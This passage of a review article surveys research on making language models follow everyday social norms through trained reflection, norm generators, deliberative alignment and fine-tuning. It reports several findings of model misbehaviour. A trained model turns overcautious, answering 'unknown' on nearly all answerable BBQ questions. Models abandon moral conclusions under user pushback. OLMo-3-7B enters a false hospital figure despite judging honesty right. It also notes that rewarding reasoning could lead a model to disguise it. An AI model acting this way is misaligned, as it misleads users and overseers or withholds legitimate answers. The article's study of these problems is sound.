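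Violation rates improved less consistently than win rates. On the held-out principles, training lowered the violation rate by 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points compared with prompted reflection for four of the models. It made no clear difference for Qwen, even though Qwen won 82.2 per cent of the comparisons. In medicine, training led to significantly fewer violations than prompted reflection only for Tulu, and in finance only for Tulu and Mistral. A deployer who mainly wants to avoid offending people therefore has less reason to train a model like Qwen than its win rate suggests.

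Bell and colleagues also compared Reflect-Reasoning with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on its own corrections but doesn't teach it to reflect while answering. They tested only Olmo-3-7B, and their version of Constitutional AI used DPO instead of the original's preference model and reinforcement learning. When both models had the principles in their prompts, Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1 per cent of comparisons on general principles, 72.4 per cent in medicine and 59.0 per cent in finance.

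These margins are smaller than those over the untrained Olmo-3-7B, which lost 84.2 per cent of the time in medicine and 70.2 per cent in finance. The Constitutional AI model, too, had apparently learned something that carried over to new principles. It also took far less compute to run, averaging 179 output tokens on the general principles, compared with 1,104 for the Reflect-Reasoning model.

### Better reflection, or just more of it?

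The trained models revise nearly every draft, whereas with prompted reflection Qwen revised 21 per cent of its drafts and Olmo-3-7B 47 per cent. The trained models might therefore win just by revising more often, so Bell and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases in which both methods revised. To check for the effect of length, they narrowed these to cases where the trained model's answer was also shorter.

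| Model | All cases: win rate over prompted reflection (%) | Both methods revised (%) | Both revised, trained answer shorter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8 | 55.0 | 45.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5 | 58.6 | Too few cases |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2 | 64.6 | Too few cases |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0 | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9 | 82.9 | 75.8 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that their models reflect better as well as more often. The evidence is good for Mistral and Tulu. It is especially convincing for Mistral, which revised 99 per cent of its drafts under prompted reflection too, so revising more often can't explain its gain. For the two Olmo models, 50 per cent is within the margins of error in the middle column, and most of the advantage seems to come from revising more often. Telling the model to revise every draft could give that benefit without training.

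The case against length as an explanation also depends on Mistral and Tulu. When Olmo-3-7B's answer was shorter, it lost slightly more often than it won, although with 62 cases this could be chance. Bell and colleagues had only 9 and 11 such cases for the two largest models. Qwen's final answers averaged 1,299 tokens, compared with 493 for prompted reflection, so length could explain much of its win rate.

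Another worry is that the small models merely copied larger ones, since GPT models wrote most of the first-stage examples and judged the answers in the second stage. To separate these influences, Bell and colleagues trained Tulu in three ways. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it won 64.4 per cent of comparisons with prompted reflection. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 79.7 per cent with the untrained Tulu as the judge and 86.9 per cent with the stronger GPT judge. A model can therefore improve its own reflection considerably once it has learned the format. But all three versions started from examples that GPT-4.1 had mostly written, so the experiment doesn't show that Tulu could have learned to reflect this well without a larger model.

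Human annotators preferred the trained model's answers to those from a system prompt and from prompted reflection, but less strongly in the second case. The majority chose the trained model's answer in 94.5 per cent of 82 comparisons with the system prompt and 75.0 per cent of 76 comparisons with prompted reflection. Individual votes against prompted reflection were closer, with 57 to 70 per cent favouring the trained model depending on the field, while the judge favoured it in 84 to 90 per cent of the same cases. The judge agreed with the majority on only 47 to 61 per cent of comparisons with prompted reflection. Training probably improves on prompted reflection, but the judge's win rates overstate the improvement.

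It is also unclear which model's answers the annotators read, because Bell and colleagues name Tulu in one place and Olmo-3-7B in another. The annotators' confirmation would be much more encouraging if they read Olmo's answers, since the method had its weakest results on Olmo and its best on Tulu.

Training to reflect made the model too cautious on BBQ, a test of stereotypes in which only some questions give enough information to identify the right person. Bell and colleagues gave the models principles against stereotyping, one of which says to base the answer on the given context. On questions that did contain the answer, the untrained model was right 48.8 per cent of the time and the trained one only 5.4 per cent, because it nearly always answered "unknown". When neither model had any principles in its prompt, the drop was smaller, from 86.9 to 80.0 per cent. The trained model seems to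 have applied the caution in the principles but not the instruction to use the context.

### What the reflection costs

A trained model processed an average of 2,148 tokens per request across models and tests, about 60 per cent as many as prompted reflection (3,487). It needs no separate instructions for the critique and doesn't have to reread its draft in a new prompt. But it generated about 1.8 times as many output tokens (1,424 compared with 805), and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

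If an output token costs k times as much as an input token, the two methods cost the same when

724 + 1,424k = 2,682 + 805k

which gives a k of about 3.2. Below that, the trained model is cheaper. At a price ratio of five, it costs about 17 per cent more than prompted reflection and four times as much as a system prompt alone, before counting the training.

Other researchers have tried to improve reflection without training. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) introduces SpecBench, which tests behavioural and safety rules in five scenarios, and Align3, a procedure that has the model reflect on the rules in stages as it answers. In the paper's experiments, such reflection improved rule-following with little extra computation. Training therefore has to beat the best available prompting procedure, but Bell and colleagues compared it only with their own prompting procedure.

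### A second model that writes the norms

Reflect-Reasoning still needs someone to write down the relevant norms. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, the generator, to do this. It reads the request and writes up to three relevant norms. An unmodified model, the responder, then answers with the request and those norms in its prompt. For a request about sunscreen, the generator might add a norm about modest clothing in the country the user plans to visit.

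The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn 610 norms from 124 countries and regions into 1,290 training scenes. In some scenes the person hasn't acted yet, in others they follow the norm, and in others they break it. In a scene about wedding etiquette, the guest might be wondering what to write, have rung Maya to apologise, or have sent the curt text. The generator has to output the same norm for all three, so describing what the person did isn't enough. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on these scenes took 37 minutes on one processor.

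Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on three collections of questions. SafeWorld has 483 requests that raise a cultural norm, each with a reference norm to compare against. CultureBank supplied 1,885 requests for advice, with references drawn from descriptions of customs on TikTok and Reddit. They also used 2,315 multiple-choice social studies questions from SOCIAL, a test of social norms.

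For free answers, a judge lists the norms an answer mentions and checks them against the reference. Coverage is the share of answers with at least one match. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's norms that match. An answer that mentions four norms, one of which matches, counts fully towards coverage but has a faithfulness of 25 per cent.

| Method, with the same 4-billion-parameter responder | SafeWorld coverage / faithfulness (%) | CultureBank coverage / faithfulness (%) | SOCIAL accuracy (%) |
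|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4 / 31.7 | 81.3 / 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Responder after fine-tuning | 58.8 / 39.1 | 78.7 / 34.9 | 83.5 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 / 43.4 | 67.7 / 18.6 | 94.6 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 / 49.3 | 74.9 / 23.7 | 94.8 |
| Trained generator (NormCraft) | 76.8 / 53.2 | 81.6 / 28.1 | 97.7 |

The trained generator came first on four of the five measures. The fine-tuned responder beat it on CultureBank faithfulness but did badly on SOCIAL, mostly because it had been trained on free-form answers and no longer gave multiple-choice answers in the right format. Training the generator instead avoids this problem because it leaves the responder unchanged.

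Most of the improvement on SafeWorld came from adding an untrained generator, which raised coverage by 20.3 points. Training the generator added another 4.1. The generator was also larger than the responder, and for at least 60 per cent of the SafeWorld requests, the generator's instructions stated that the described conduct violated a norm. A deployer could not give such a strong hint to an assistant that has to notice the problem with Maya's message unaided.

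When two people scored a sample of 50 SafeWorld requests, NormCraft's coverage was 73.0 per cent, 22 points higher than that of the responder alone. The untrained generator with three examples did slightly better, at 75.0 per cent, but the difference is well within the margin of error. These scores support writing norms in a separate step, but they provide no evidence that training the generator helps on this test.

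Training lowered SafeWorld coverage for two of the five generator sizes, from 75.4 to 73.1 per cent at 4 billion parameters and from 80.5 to 78.1 per cent at 27 billion, but it raised faithfulness at every size. This is probably because just over half of the training examples contained a single norm, so the generators learned to list fewer norms and select them more strictly.

The test closest to everyday manners is Moral Stories, where the generator had to state the norm behind a short narrative. A judge rated the match with the original norm at 0.80 out of 1 for the untrained generator, 0.83 for the trained one, and 0.85 for the untrained one with three examples in its prompt. Training on customs from around the world helped with ordinary American norms, but slightly less than adding the examples did.

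Stronger responders also gain less. On SOCIAL, the trained generator raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3.5 model from 67.9 to 84.1 per cent but lowered the 27-billion-parameter version's from 99.3 to 98.9, or about nine more mistakes. When a model already applies the norms correctly, guidance from a smaller model can do little except introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues add that a wrong or overly broad norm can lead the responder to a wrong answer, and that the generator's output includes no indication of confidence.

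### Deliberative alignment at OpenAI

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known commercial use of trained reflection. OpenAI taught its o-series models to reason about the company's safety policies before answering. The norms come from these policies, which cover subjects such as self-harm, harassment and medical advice, and specify the tone of an answer as well as its content.

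The researchers begin with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They give it a request and the relevant policy, and instruct it to cite that policy in its reasoning. A judge model scores each result several times, and only the lowest score is kept because a single scoring may miss a problem. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts of the best examples and fine-tune the model on them, so it must learn to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it. In a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the judge sees the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might encourage the model to disguise it.

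Guan and colleagues considered putting the policies in the prompt instead, but objected that reading pages of rules would slow down every harmless request and that the model might overlook the relevant part. They also report that their trained models followed the policies more reliably than models given them when answering. This is an argument against putting the norms in the prompt, at least for a company with one long and fairly stable rulebook. It is weaker for a wedding-planning service with a dozen norms that change every season.

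The results on tone are the most relevant to manners. For requests about self-harm, where the policy calls for a supportive answer that gives no dangerous help, GPT-4o followed the style guidelines 4 per cent of the time and o1 92 per cent. An earlier model, o1-preview, followed them 1 per cent of the time. It had received the fine-tuning but not the policy-based reward in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reward produced most of the improvement. The comparison isn't controlled, because o1 differed from o1-preview in other ways, but it agrees with the experiment on Tulu, in which the model learned the format from supervised fine-tuning and got most of its gain over prompted reflection from reinforcement learning.

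Smaller developers can copy the method by having a strong reasoning model write the training examples for a weaker one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies this approach and attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the weaker models they started from. If that is right, a model can learn to reason about a policy and still sometimes behave as it did before the training.

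OpenAI has since published a broader test of whether its models follow its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how they should behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations, most of them simple and everyday. In one, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Each conversation comes with a short note on what counts as compliance, which in this case means replying with only one haiku.

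GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of the conversations, o3 in 80 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, which answer without extended reasoning, complied nearly as often, in 82 and 84 per cent.

The test scores whole models, so it can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. The Model Spec has also changed since OpenAI trained the older models, which puts them at a disadvantage. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also scored highest, so its own score may be inflated. The gap between Thinking and Instant models is still informative, because both kinds were graded the same way. The gap shrank from seven points between the two GPT-5 models to three between the later pair, so on simple requests OpenAI's models now seem to follow most of the rules without much reflection when they answer.

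## Does self-critique correct a judgement or only its wording?

Suppose an assistant drafts "Can't make Saturday after all, have a great day!", then reviews it and adds "So sorry for the short notice!" The model may have already learned that late cancellations upset people, but applied this only once the review raised the subject. Or the instruction to be considerate may simply have made apologetic phrases more probable, without the model identifying any problem in the draft.

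Maya gets the same message whichever explanation is right, but the two predict different failures. A model that recognises why the draft is rude should also avoid inventing an excuse, while one that only adds apologetic phrases might write "So sorry, I have food poisoning!" and rate the result 5 out of 5.

Supporters of reflection think it helps a model use knowledge of norms that it had failed to apply, while sceptics think it mostly changes the wording of its answer. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from papers whose first author is Guangliang Liu of Michigan State University (not the Liu who tested the French translations). These papers cover toxicity and social bias, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to manners.

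### Looking for toxicity inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers can search hidden states for traces of a concept with a linear probe. To build one for toxicity, they train a simple classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The classifier's weights form a direction w in the same space as the hidden states. The angle between a hidden state h and that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present:

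cos(h, w) = (h · w) ÷ (|h| × |w|)

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, used such probes on Mistral 7B, which they chose because it had no safety training. Their toxicity classifier was right 91 per cent of the time. For stereotypes, instead of using a classifier, they compared the model's hidden states with those of ten biased statements. They then told the model to correct its answers, for ten rounds on a toxicity test and five on tests of stereotypes and pronouns.

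The answers improved on every test, but the hidden states changed little. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the later layers scored about 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best. Liu and colleagues infer that intrinsic self-correction is superficial. They hypothesize that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a more acceptable answer but leaves the immoral associations in place.

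The difference between 1.03 and 0.98 is small but may matter. The score ranges from 0 to 2, which suggests that it is one minus the cosine between the hidden state and the probe. If so, the hidden states are almost at right angles to the probe in both cases. A hidden state in Mistral 7B has 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A change of 0.05 is about three times that. Hidden states aren't random, so the comparison is rough, but a shift this small could still affect the output.

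Another result from the study suggests that small shifts do matter. The researchers used differences in the bias scores to predict whether a reworded instruction would correct an answer that the model had got wrong under another wording. They were right 88 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of bias.

Liu and colleagues also tried an instruction that contained the right answer. Accuracy rose from about 64 per cent to 100 per cent, but the bias score didn't fall to its minimum. They conclude that a model can make a moral choice while its hidden states remain partly immoral. It is equally reasonable to conclude that the score measures something other than the choice.

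They then measured attention heads, which pass information between words, separately from feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as stores of knowledge. On the multiple-choice tests, repeated correction made the attention heads less biased but the feed-forward layers more biased than without correction. It looks as if the model rearranged words without changing what it had stored. However, accuracy on those tests peaked in the first round, and the researchers credit that round's gains mainly to less biased feed-forward layers.

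To recognise "a bunch of cowards" as an insult, a model has to represent the insult, so a probe might score its hidden state as toxic because the model has recognised the problem. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained probes to identify which ethical theory a step of reasoning drew on in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes worked best at layer 63 of 81, but the researchers estimated that intervening at layer 6 would do most to stop the model switching between theories. To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to alter the hidden state while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

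### Adding text and leaving the insult in

The sceptics' evidence from the answers themselves is more convincing. Liu and colleagues followed 300 toxicity prompts through several rounds of correction. For 87 per cent of them, the model tended to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless text after it. One answer reported that the footballer Hope Solo had called Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". In the next round, the model added that many people had found the remark toxic and that Solo had apologised. In the round after that, it added a sentence about her suspension but kept the insult.

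The researchers describe the models as often unaware of the toxic phrase. That can't be quite right in this example, because the added text calls the remark toxic. Keeping a quotation in a news story is defensible, but the model's task was to produce non-toxic text, and the insult remained after two corrections. The test scored whole answers for toxicity, so harmless additions may have lowered the score just by diluting the insult.

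How much this habit matters depends on the norm. If the draft to Maya lacks an apology, adding "I'm so sorry to do this two days before" repairs it, although the breezy "have a great day!" may still grate. If the draft contains an invented illness, the model has to delete it, because no addition will help. A test of self-critique on everyday norms should therefore report omissions and offending content separately.

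### Can models tell which of their answers is better?

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Self-correction again worked well. On questions about age stereotypes, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 58.6 to 87.0 per cent with a general instruction, and to 99.3 per cent when the model also reasoned before answering.

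The researchers then checked whether the models recognised what they were correcting. For toxicity, they showed a model two of its own answers from the same series of corrections and asked which was less toxic. For stereotypes, they asked it to name the group the passage stereotyped. When its input included the earlier corrections, Mistral got worse at naming the group for four of the six kinds of bias but better at picking the less toxic answer. Its accuracy at picking the less toxic answer was still lower than the share of answers that correction had made less toxic. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can correct their answers without being sensitive to what was wrong with them.

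Both tests have problems. Two answers from the same series may be nearly identical, especially if the model only added a sentence, and people might also struggle to choose between them. There is also no clear reason why accuracy at picking the better of two answers should match the share of answers that improved. An instruction to avoid stereotypes might make a model less likely to name any group, which would lower its score even if it had recognized the stereotype.

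The researchers also claim that models fail to make effective use of feedback from another model. On the toxicity test, removing the feedback from Mistral's input hardly changed their measurements of its hidden states. But its answers had an average toxicity score of 0.022 with feedback and 0.043 with a general instruction alone, so the measurements probably miss some of the feedback's effect. More worryingly, reasoning and feedback together gave a worse score (0.029) than feedback alone. The researchers found that the model tended to follow its own reasoning over the more useful feedback.

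"Not innate in language models" is a broad conclusion to draw from three small models. The ability to recognise bad answers evidently varies between models, as it did in the French translation tests. It also seems trainable, since Mistral and Tulu with Reflect-Reasoning training still outperformed prompted reflection when both methods revised their drafts.

### Small models, and answers that stop changing

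Ganguli and colleagues had found moral self-correction only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested seven models ranging from 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Every model with at least 3.8 billion gave less biased answers when told to avoid bias. The smallest of these, Phi-3, had undergone safety training and beat even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions about stereotypes. The researchers credit the safety training, but they tested only one model of that size, and it differed from the others in many ways.

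Small models improved when told not to be biased, and improved further when told to avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. So they could apply a fairly abstract norm without being given the answer, as supporters of reflection would expect.

However, when the instruction told the models to give biased answers, the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 became more biased on every test. Liu and colleagues argue that self-correction is therefore not a form of moral reasoning. The result shows that these models will follow a bad instruction, but it isn't evidence that they can't identify bias, because a model has to identify which answer is biased to give it on request.

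Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of why correction helps and why repeating it eventually stops helping. On the toxicity test, the answers settled after about six rounds, and on multiple-choice questions usually after one. The researchers suppose that the input makes either a moral or an immoral concept active in the model, and that the active concept influences the answer:

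p(answer) = p(moral) × p(answer | moral) + p(immoral) × p(answer | immoral)

Suppose a model apologises to Maya 90 per cent of the time when a considerate concept is active and 20 per cent of the time when a careless one is. If the considerate concept is active 30 per cent of the time and the careless one otherwise, the model apologises in 41 per cent of messages (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2). If an instruction makes the considerate concept active 90 per cent of the time, the model apologises in 83 per cent of messages. Once the considerate concept is nearly always active, repeating the instruction can do little to raise this rate further.

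The measurements fit this account. Over successive rounds, the hidden states moved towards the non-toxic end of the probe and stayed there, and the model became less uncertain about its answers. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the hidden states immediately became more toxic despite the earlier moral instructions, so any improvement evidently lasts only while the instructions support it.

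This puts the truth between the two sides. The model must already know how considerate people write, or activating the concept of consideration would achieve nothing. But it doesn't need to find the fault in its draft, so it could settle on a warm, apologetic message based on an invented illness, and further rounds of "be considerate" might never remove the lie.

### A review that the right words can fool

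Reflect revises a draft only if the model finds a fault in it, so a draft that sounds compliant but isn't can go unrevised. Bell and colleagues use this to explain why their fine-tuned models could do worse inside Reflect than an ordinary model. They suspect the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name.

For Maya, such a model might draft "I acknowledge the short notice and apologise for any inconvenience. Have a great day!" The draft mentions both norms, so it passes the review, though a friend might well find it colder than no apology at all. Bell and colleagues add that when the review did flag a draft, the draft's faults may have been harder to criticise because it was nearly right. They haven't tested either explanation.

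If they are right, the case supports the sceptics, because a model that judged the conduct would not approve an answer just for naming a principle. But these models were trained on answers full of such names, and an ordinary model's review is probably less likely to make this mistake.

### Thinking on and thinking off

In many recent models, a deployer can switch extended reasoning on or off without changing the parameters. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used this setting to compare five models' answers with and without extended reasoning on 100 moral scenarios, including runaway trolleys, loyalty and autonomous weapons. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences.

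| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed (%) | Named theory changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 | 15 |

For every model, thinking changed the theory given as the reason more often than the verdict, as sceptics would predict. However, the models chose from six theory labels and only two verdicts, so the theory had more ways to change. Answers also varied across three runs in the same mode, the verdict on up to 7 scenarios and the theory on 4 to 22, so much of the change in the table could be noise. Claude's low figure may also be weak evidence about reflection, because 33 tokens of thinking is only a sentence or two.

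Madur found that verdicts were more consistent with thinking in some cases. In ten scenarios that each appeared in three versions with different demographic details, DeepSeek's verdict depended on those details in three scenarios without thinking and in one with it. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from two to one. But when scenarios were reworded, Claude and DeepSeek each gave matching verdicts within all ten pairs without thinking, and within only nine with it.

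Thinking also seemed to bring the models closer together on 21 scenarios where they had disagreed, raising the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur warns that this increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. He also picked the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them when not thinking, so agreement would probably have risen on a second run even without thinking. Across all the scenarios, agreement corrected for chance hardly changed, from 0.78 without thinking to 0.79 with it. The scenarios also have no answer key, so a changed verdict could be better or worse.

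People may also reach many moral verdicts before they reason about them. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 psychology experiment in which an extra mental task stopped people from rationalising their moral judgements but left the judgements intact. They infer that people judge using norms they can't easily put into words, then justify those judgements using norms they can. If models work similarly, extended thinking would change the justification more than the verdict. Leibo and colleagues also cite several studies in which longer reasoning made language models perform worse.

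### How the reasons shift along the way

The study by Huang and colleagues examines the steps in models' reasoning, and two of its three datasets, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, concern everyday norms. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each judged about 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each.

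The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and stayed the same throughout only about one response in six. In the wedding case, a model might begin with the guest's promise to attend, move on to what a good friend would do, and then consider how upset Maya will be. Such changes can be sensible, and they may be smaller than they sound. The leading theory averaged only 24 to 29 points, where an even split would give 20, so a small shift in emphasis could produce a new leader. All three models moved towards consequences at the third step, perhaps because the instruction to consider several perspectives encourages them to compare costs and benefits.

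A separate experiment on 100 scenarios tested whether the content of the reasoning affects the verdict. Across six OpenAI models, average accuracy was 53.8 per cent with free-form answers and 60.8 per cent with the four steps. When the researchers kept the four steps but required the models to reason within a single theory, accuracy fell to 53.4 per cent. Only the permitted reasons had changed, so they must have influenced the verdicts. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that reflection changes only the wording. Someone told to judge a late cancellation only by what self-interested bargainers would agree to might well disagree with the crowdworkers who labelled it.

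The verdicts were easy to shift. Huang and colleagues challenged each of 40 responses with an argument from consequences, an appeal to authority and an appeal to emotion. The models changed or softened their position in 88 per cent of challenges when their reasoning had switched between theories, and in 68 per cent when it had kept to one. Even 68 per cent is high, though the researchers emphasise the difference. If a user replied "Etiquette experts say no apology is needed", a model that had just concluded that an apology was needed might well abandon that conclusion.

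### An experiment that would separate the two views

The closest existing experiment compares what a model judges to be right with what it does. For *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 wrote 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm brings some advantage. In one, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless an administrator reports a shorter average waiting time than the true one. The model being tested first says which option the administrator should choose. In a separate conversation, it plays the administrator and picks an option immediately. OLMo-3-7B judged that reporting the true figure was right, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts.

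In the scenarios that passed the study's checks, this model took the action it had judged to be wrong in about one of every five trials, and less often when the researchers removed the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap. The test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer built by training the same Llama base model differently.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether reflection closes the gap between a model's judgements and its choices by having the two models with such a gap reason about the stakes before acting. For comparison, the models also did a non-moral task of the same length. Reasoning about the stakes moved their choices closer to their own judgements than the other task did, so the improvement didn't come only from producing more text. This is good evidence that reflection can change what a model does as well as how it phrases an answer.

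But it is unclear what the models were reflecting on. In further scenarios where following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still pushed OLMo-3 and a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards the rule. Reasoning had only about a seventh of its earlier effect on Llama-3.1, which tended to contact the person who could give approval. When reflecting, two of the three models apparently considered the stated rule more than who would get hurt.

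A version for everyday norms would need drafts whose wording follows a norm while the conduct breaks it, or the reverse. Suppose the user has told the model that they don't feel like going to the wedding, and the model has to review two messages against the norms about apologising and not inventing excuses.

| Draft to Maya | A model that judges the conduct | A model that reacts to the wording |
|---|---|---|
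| "So sorry for the short notice! I have food poisoning." | Objects to the lie | Passes it because it apologises |
| "Maya, I feel awful about letting you down two days before your wedding." | Passes it | Objects that it doesn't contain "sorry" |

Researchers could then give the model a mock calendar and inbox, have it either review the norms or do an unrelated task of the same length, and see whether it writes to Maya or just presses "decline". If the review changes only the wording, it should not affect which of these the model does. With an open model, they could also suppress the hidden-state direction for rudeness during the review. If the model then stopped flagging rude drafts but still flagged spelling mistakes, it must have been using its representation of rudeness.

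## Does fine-tuning on norms carry over to new situations?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand considerate messages about cancelled dinners, trips and parties, and the model then writes a good cancellation message to Maya. It may have learned a norm like "acknowledge the trouble you cause people", which would also apply when a user returns a friend's car with a scratch on it. Or it may only have learned to apologise near words such as "cancel" and "can't make it", in which case it might just write "Thanks for the loan!" to the car's owner. Testing the model on more cancellations wouldn't show which of these it had learned.

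No developer can collect examples of every social situation, so supporters of fine-tuning rely on models learning something like the norm itself. Sceptics think models mostly learn associations between wordings, which fail in situations that differ slightly from the training data.

### Similar wording and similar norms

Guangliang Liu, who led much of the sceptical work on self-correction, has similar doubts about fine-tuning. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fine-tuned model handles a new situation well mainly when its training data contained a similar one.

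The experiments used Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC), which pairs prompts with chatbots' replies. Each item has a situation, a rule of thumb, a short judgement and a moral foundation. Moral foundations come from a theory in psychology that sorts moral concerns into a few broad kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. In one item, a coworker has crashed into someone's car, and the car's owner reminds the coworker to pay for the repair. The rule of thumb is that people who crash into a car should pay for the repair, the judgement is "you should", and the foundation is fairness.

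The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA in six ways. In two, the model learned to write the rule of thumb, either directly or after naming the foundation. In the other four, it learned to write the judgement, either directly or after the foundation, the rule or both. During testing, the model had to produce these intermediate steps itself. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much the wording overlaps with the reference, from 0 to 1.

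| What the model wrote | Mistral: Social Chemistry | Mistral: MIC | Llama 3: Social Chemistry | Llama 3: MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0.213 | 0.168 | 0.343 | 0.332 |
| Foundation, then rule | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| Judgement | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.440 | 0.109 |
| Foundation, then judgement | 0.464 | 0.314 | 0.411 | 0.254 |
| Rule, then judgement | 0.464 | 0.061 | 0.400 | 0.061 |
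| Foundation, rule, then judgement | 0.463 | 0.306 | 0.370 | 0.314 |

Naming the moral foundation first roughly doubled most of Mistral's scores. It helped Llama 3 on MIC but not on Social Chemistry 101, where every extra step lowered the score. Word overlap is a crude measure of moral judgement, since "you should" and "you shouldn't" partly overlap despite having opposite meanings.

To find out where the gains came from, Liu and colleagues compared each test situation with a random sample of training situations. They scored each training situation as follows:

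similarity = cos(h_train, h_test) × p_θ(training judgement | training situation)

Here h is the model's hidden state for a situation, and the second factor gives less weight to training examples that the model hasn't learned well. The researchers then split the sample in half by this score and checked whether, for each test situation, the model gave higher probabilities to the judgements from the more similar half. It did for at least 97 per cent of the test situations, and for at least 91 per cent when they repeated the check with rules of thumb. Chance would give about 50 per cent.

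Liu and colleagues conclude that generalization depends on similarity, but their measure of similarity is flawed. A common judgement such as "it's bad" is fairly probable in almost any situation, so the second factor tends to put it in the "similar" half. The model also tends to give it a high probability for the test situation, even if the two situations have nothing in common. Liu and colleagues also didn't report whether the models made more mistakes on test situations far from the training data, which would be the most direct evidence for their claim.

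### The pragmatic dilemma

Liu and colleagues attribute poor generalization to what they call the pragmatic dilemma. Pragmatics is the part of meaning that depends on context as well as the words. For example, one situation in Social Chemistry 101 is "Not telling my mom I smoke weed." No word in the sentence marks anything as wrong, so a reader has to know what mothers generally expect to be told and that keeping quiet can be a way to evade them.

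The dataset puts this situation under authority, together with "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party." The two sentences share almost no words. A language model learns what words mean from the words that appear around them, which gives it little basis for grouping these situations together. Training can make it give them the same label, but this conflicts with the similarities it has already learned, and it may memorise each case separately. The message to Maya poses the same problem, because the wording of "Can't make Saturday after all, have a great day!" is friendly.

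As evidence, the researchers trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to name the moral foundation. It learned the rules of thumb in the training data almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. They then reduced the task to two labels and increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000. Accuracy on a sentiment task, used for comparison, kept rising towards 100 per cent. The extra examples did not improve accuracy on the moral task for Social Chemistry 101 and improved it very little for MIC.

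Inconsistent labels could explain this result. For example, it is unclear whether throwing a child out of his own party is about authority or care. If annotators labelled such cases inconsistently, a model could memorise their answers and still fail on new cases, however many examples it had. Delphi, which only had to judge whether actions were acceptable, did keep improving with more data.

The researchers also checked whether the ten most similar training situations had the same foundation as the test situation. In most cases, naming the foundation during training didn't make matches more common, so they infer that the models still relied on surface meaning. But on the sentiment task, only about half of the similar examples had the same label, which is what chance would give with two labels, even though sentiment models generalize well. So this check can't show that a model generalizes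 badly.

### Turning the norms upside down

An older experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can do well on held-out norms without relying much on them. In *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) tested whether fine-tuning could teach a model the norms of a group that disagrees with the majority. They had a language model rewrite the norms in Moral Stories as their opposites, so that "Not tipping your server is rude" became "You should not tip your server". They kept the actions the same but swapped their labels, so leaving a tip now counted as wrong. Raters approved about 95 per cent of a sample of 200 rewritten norms.

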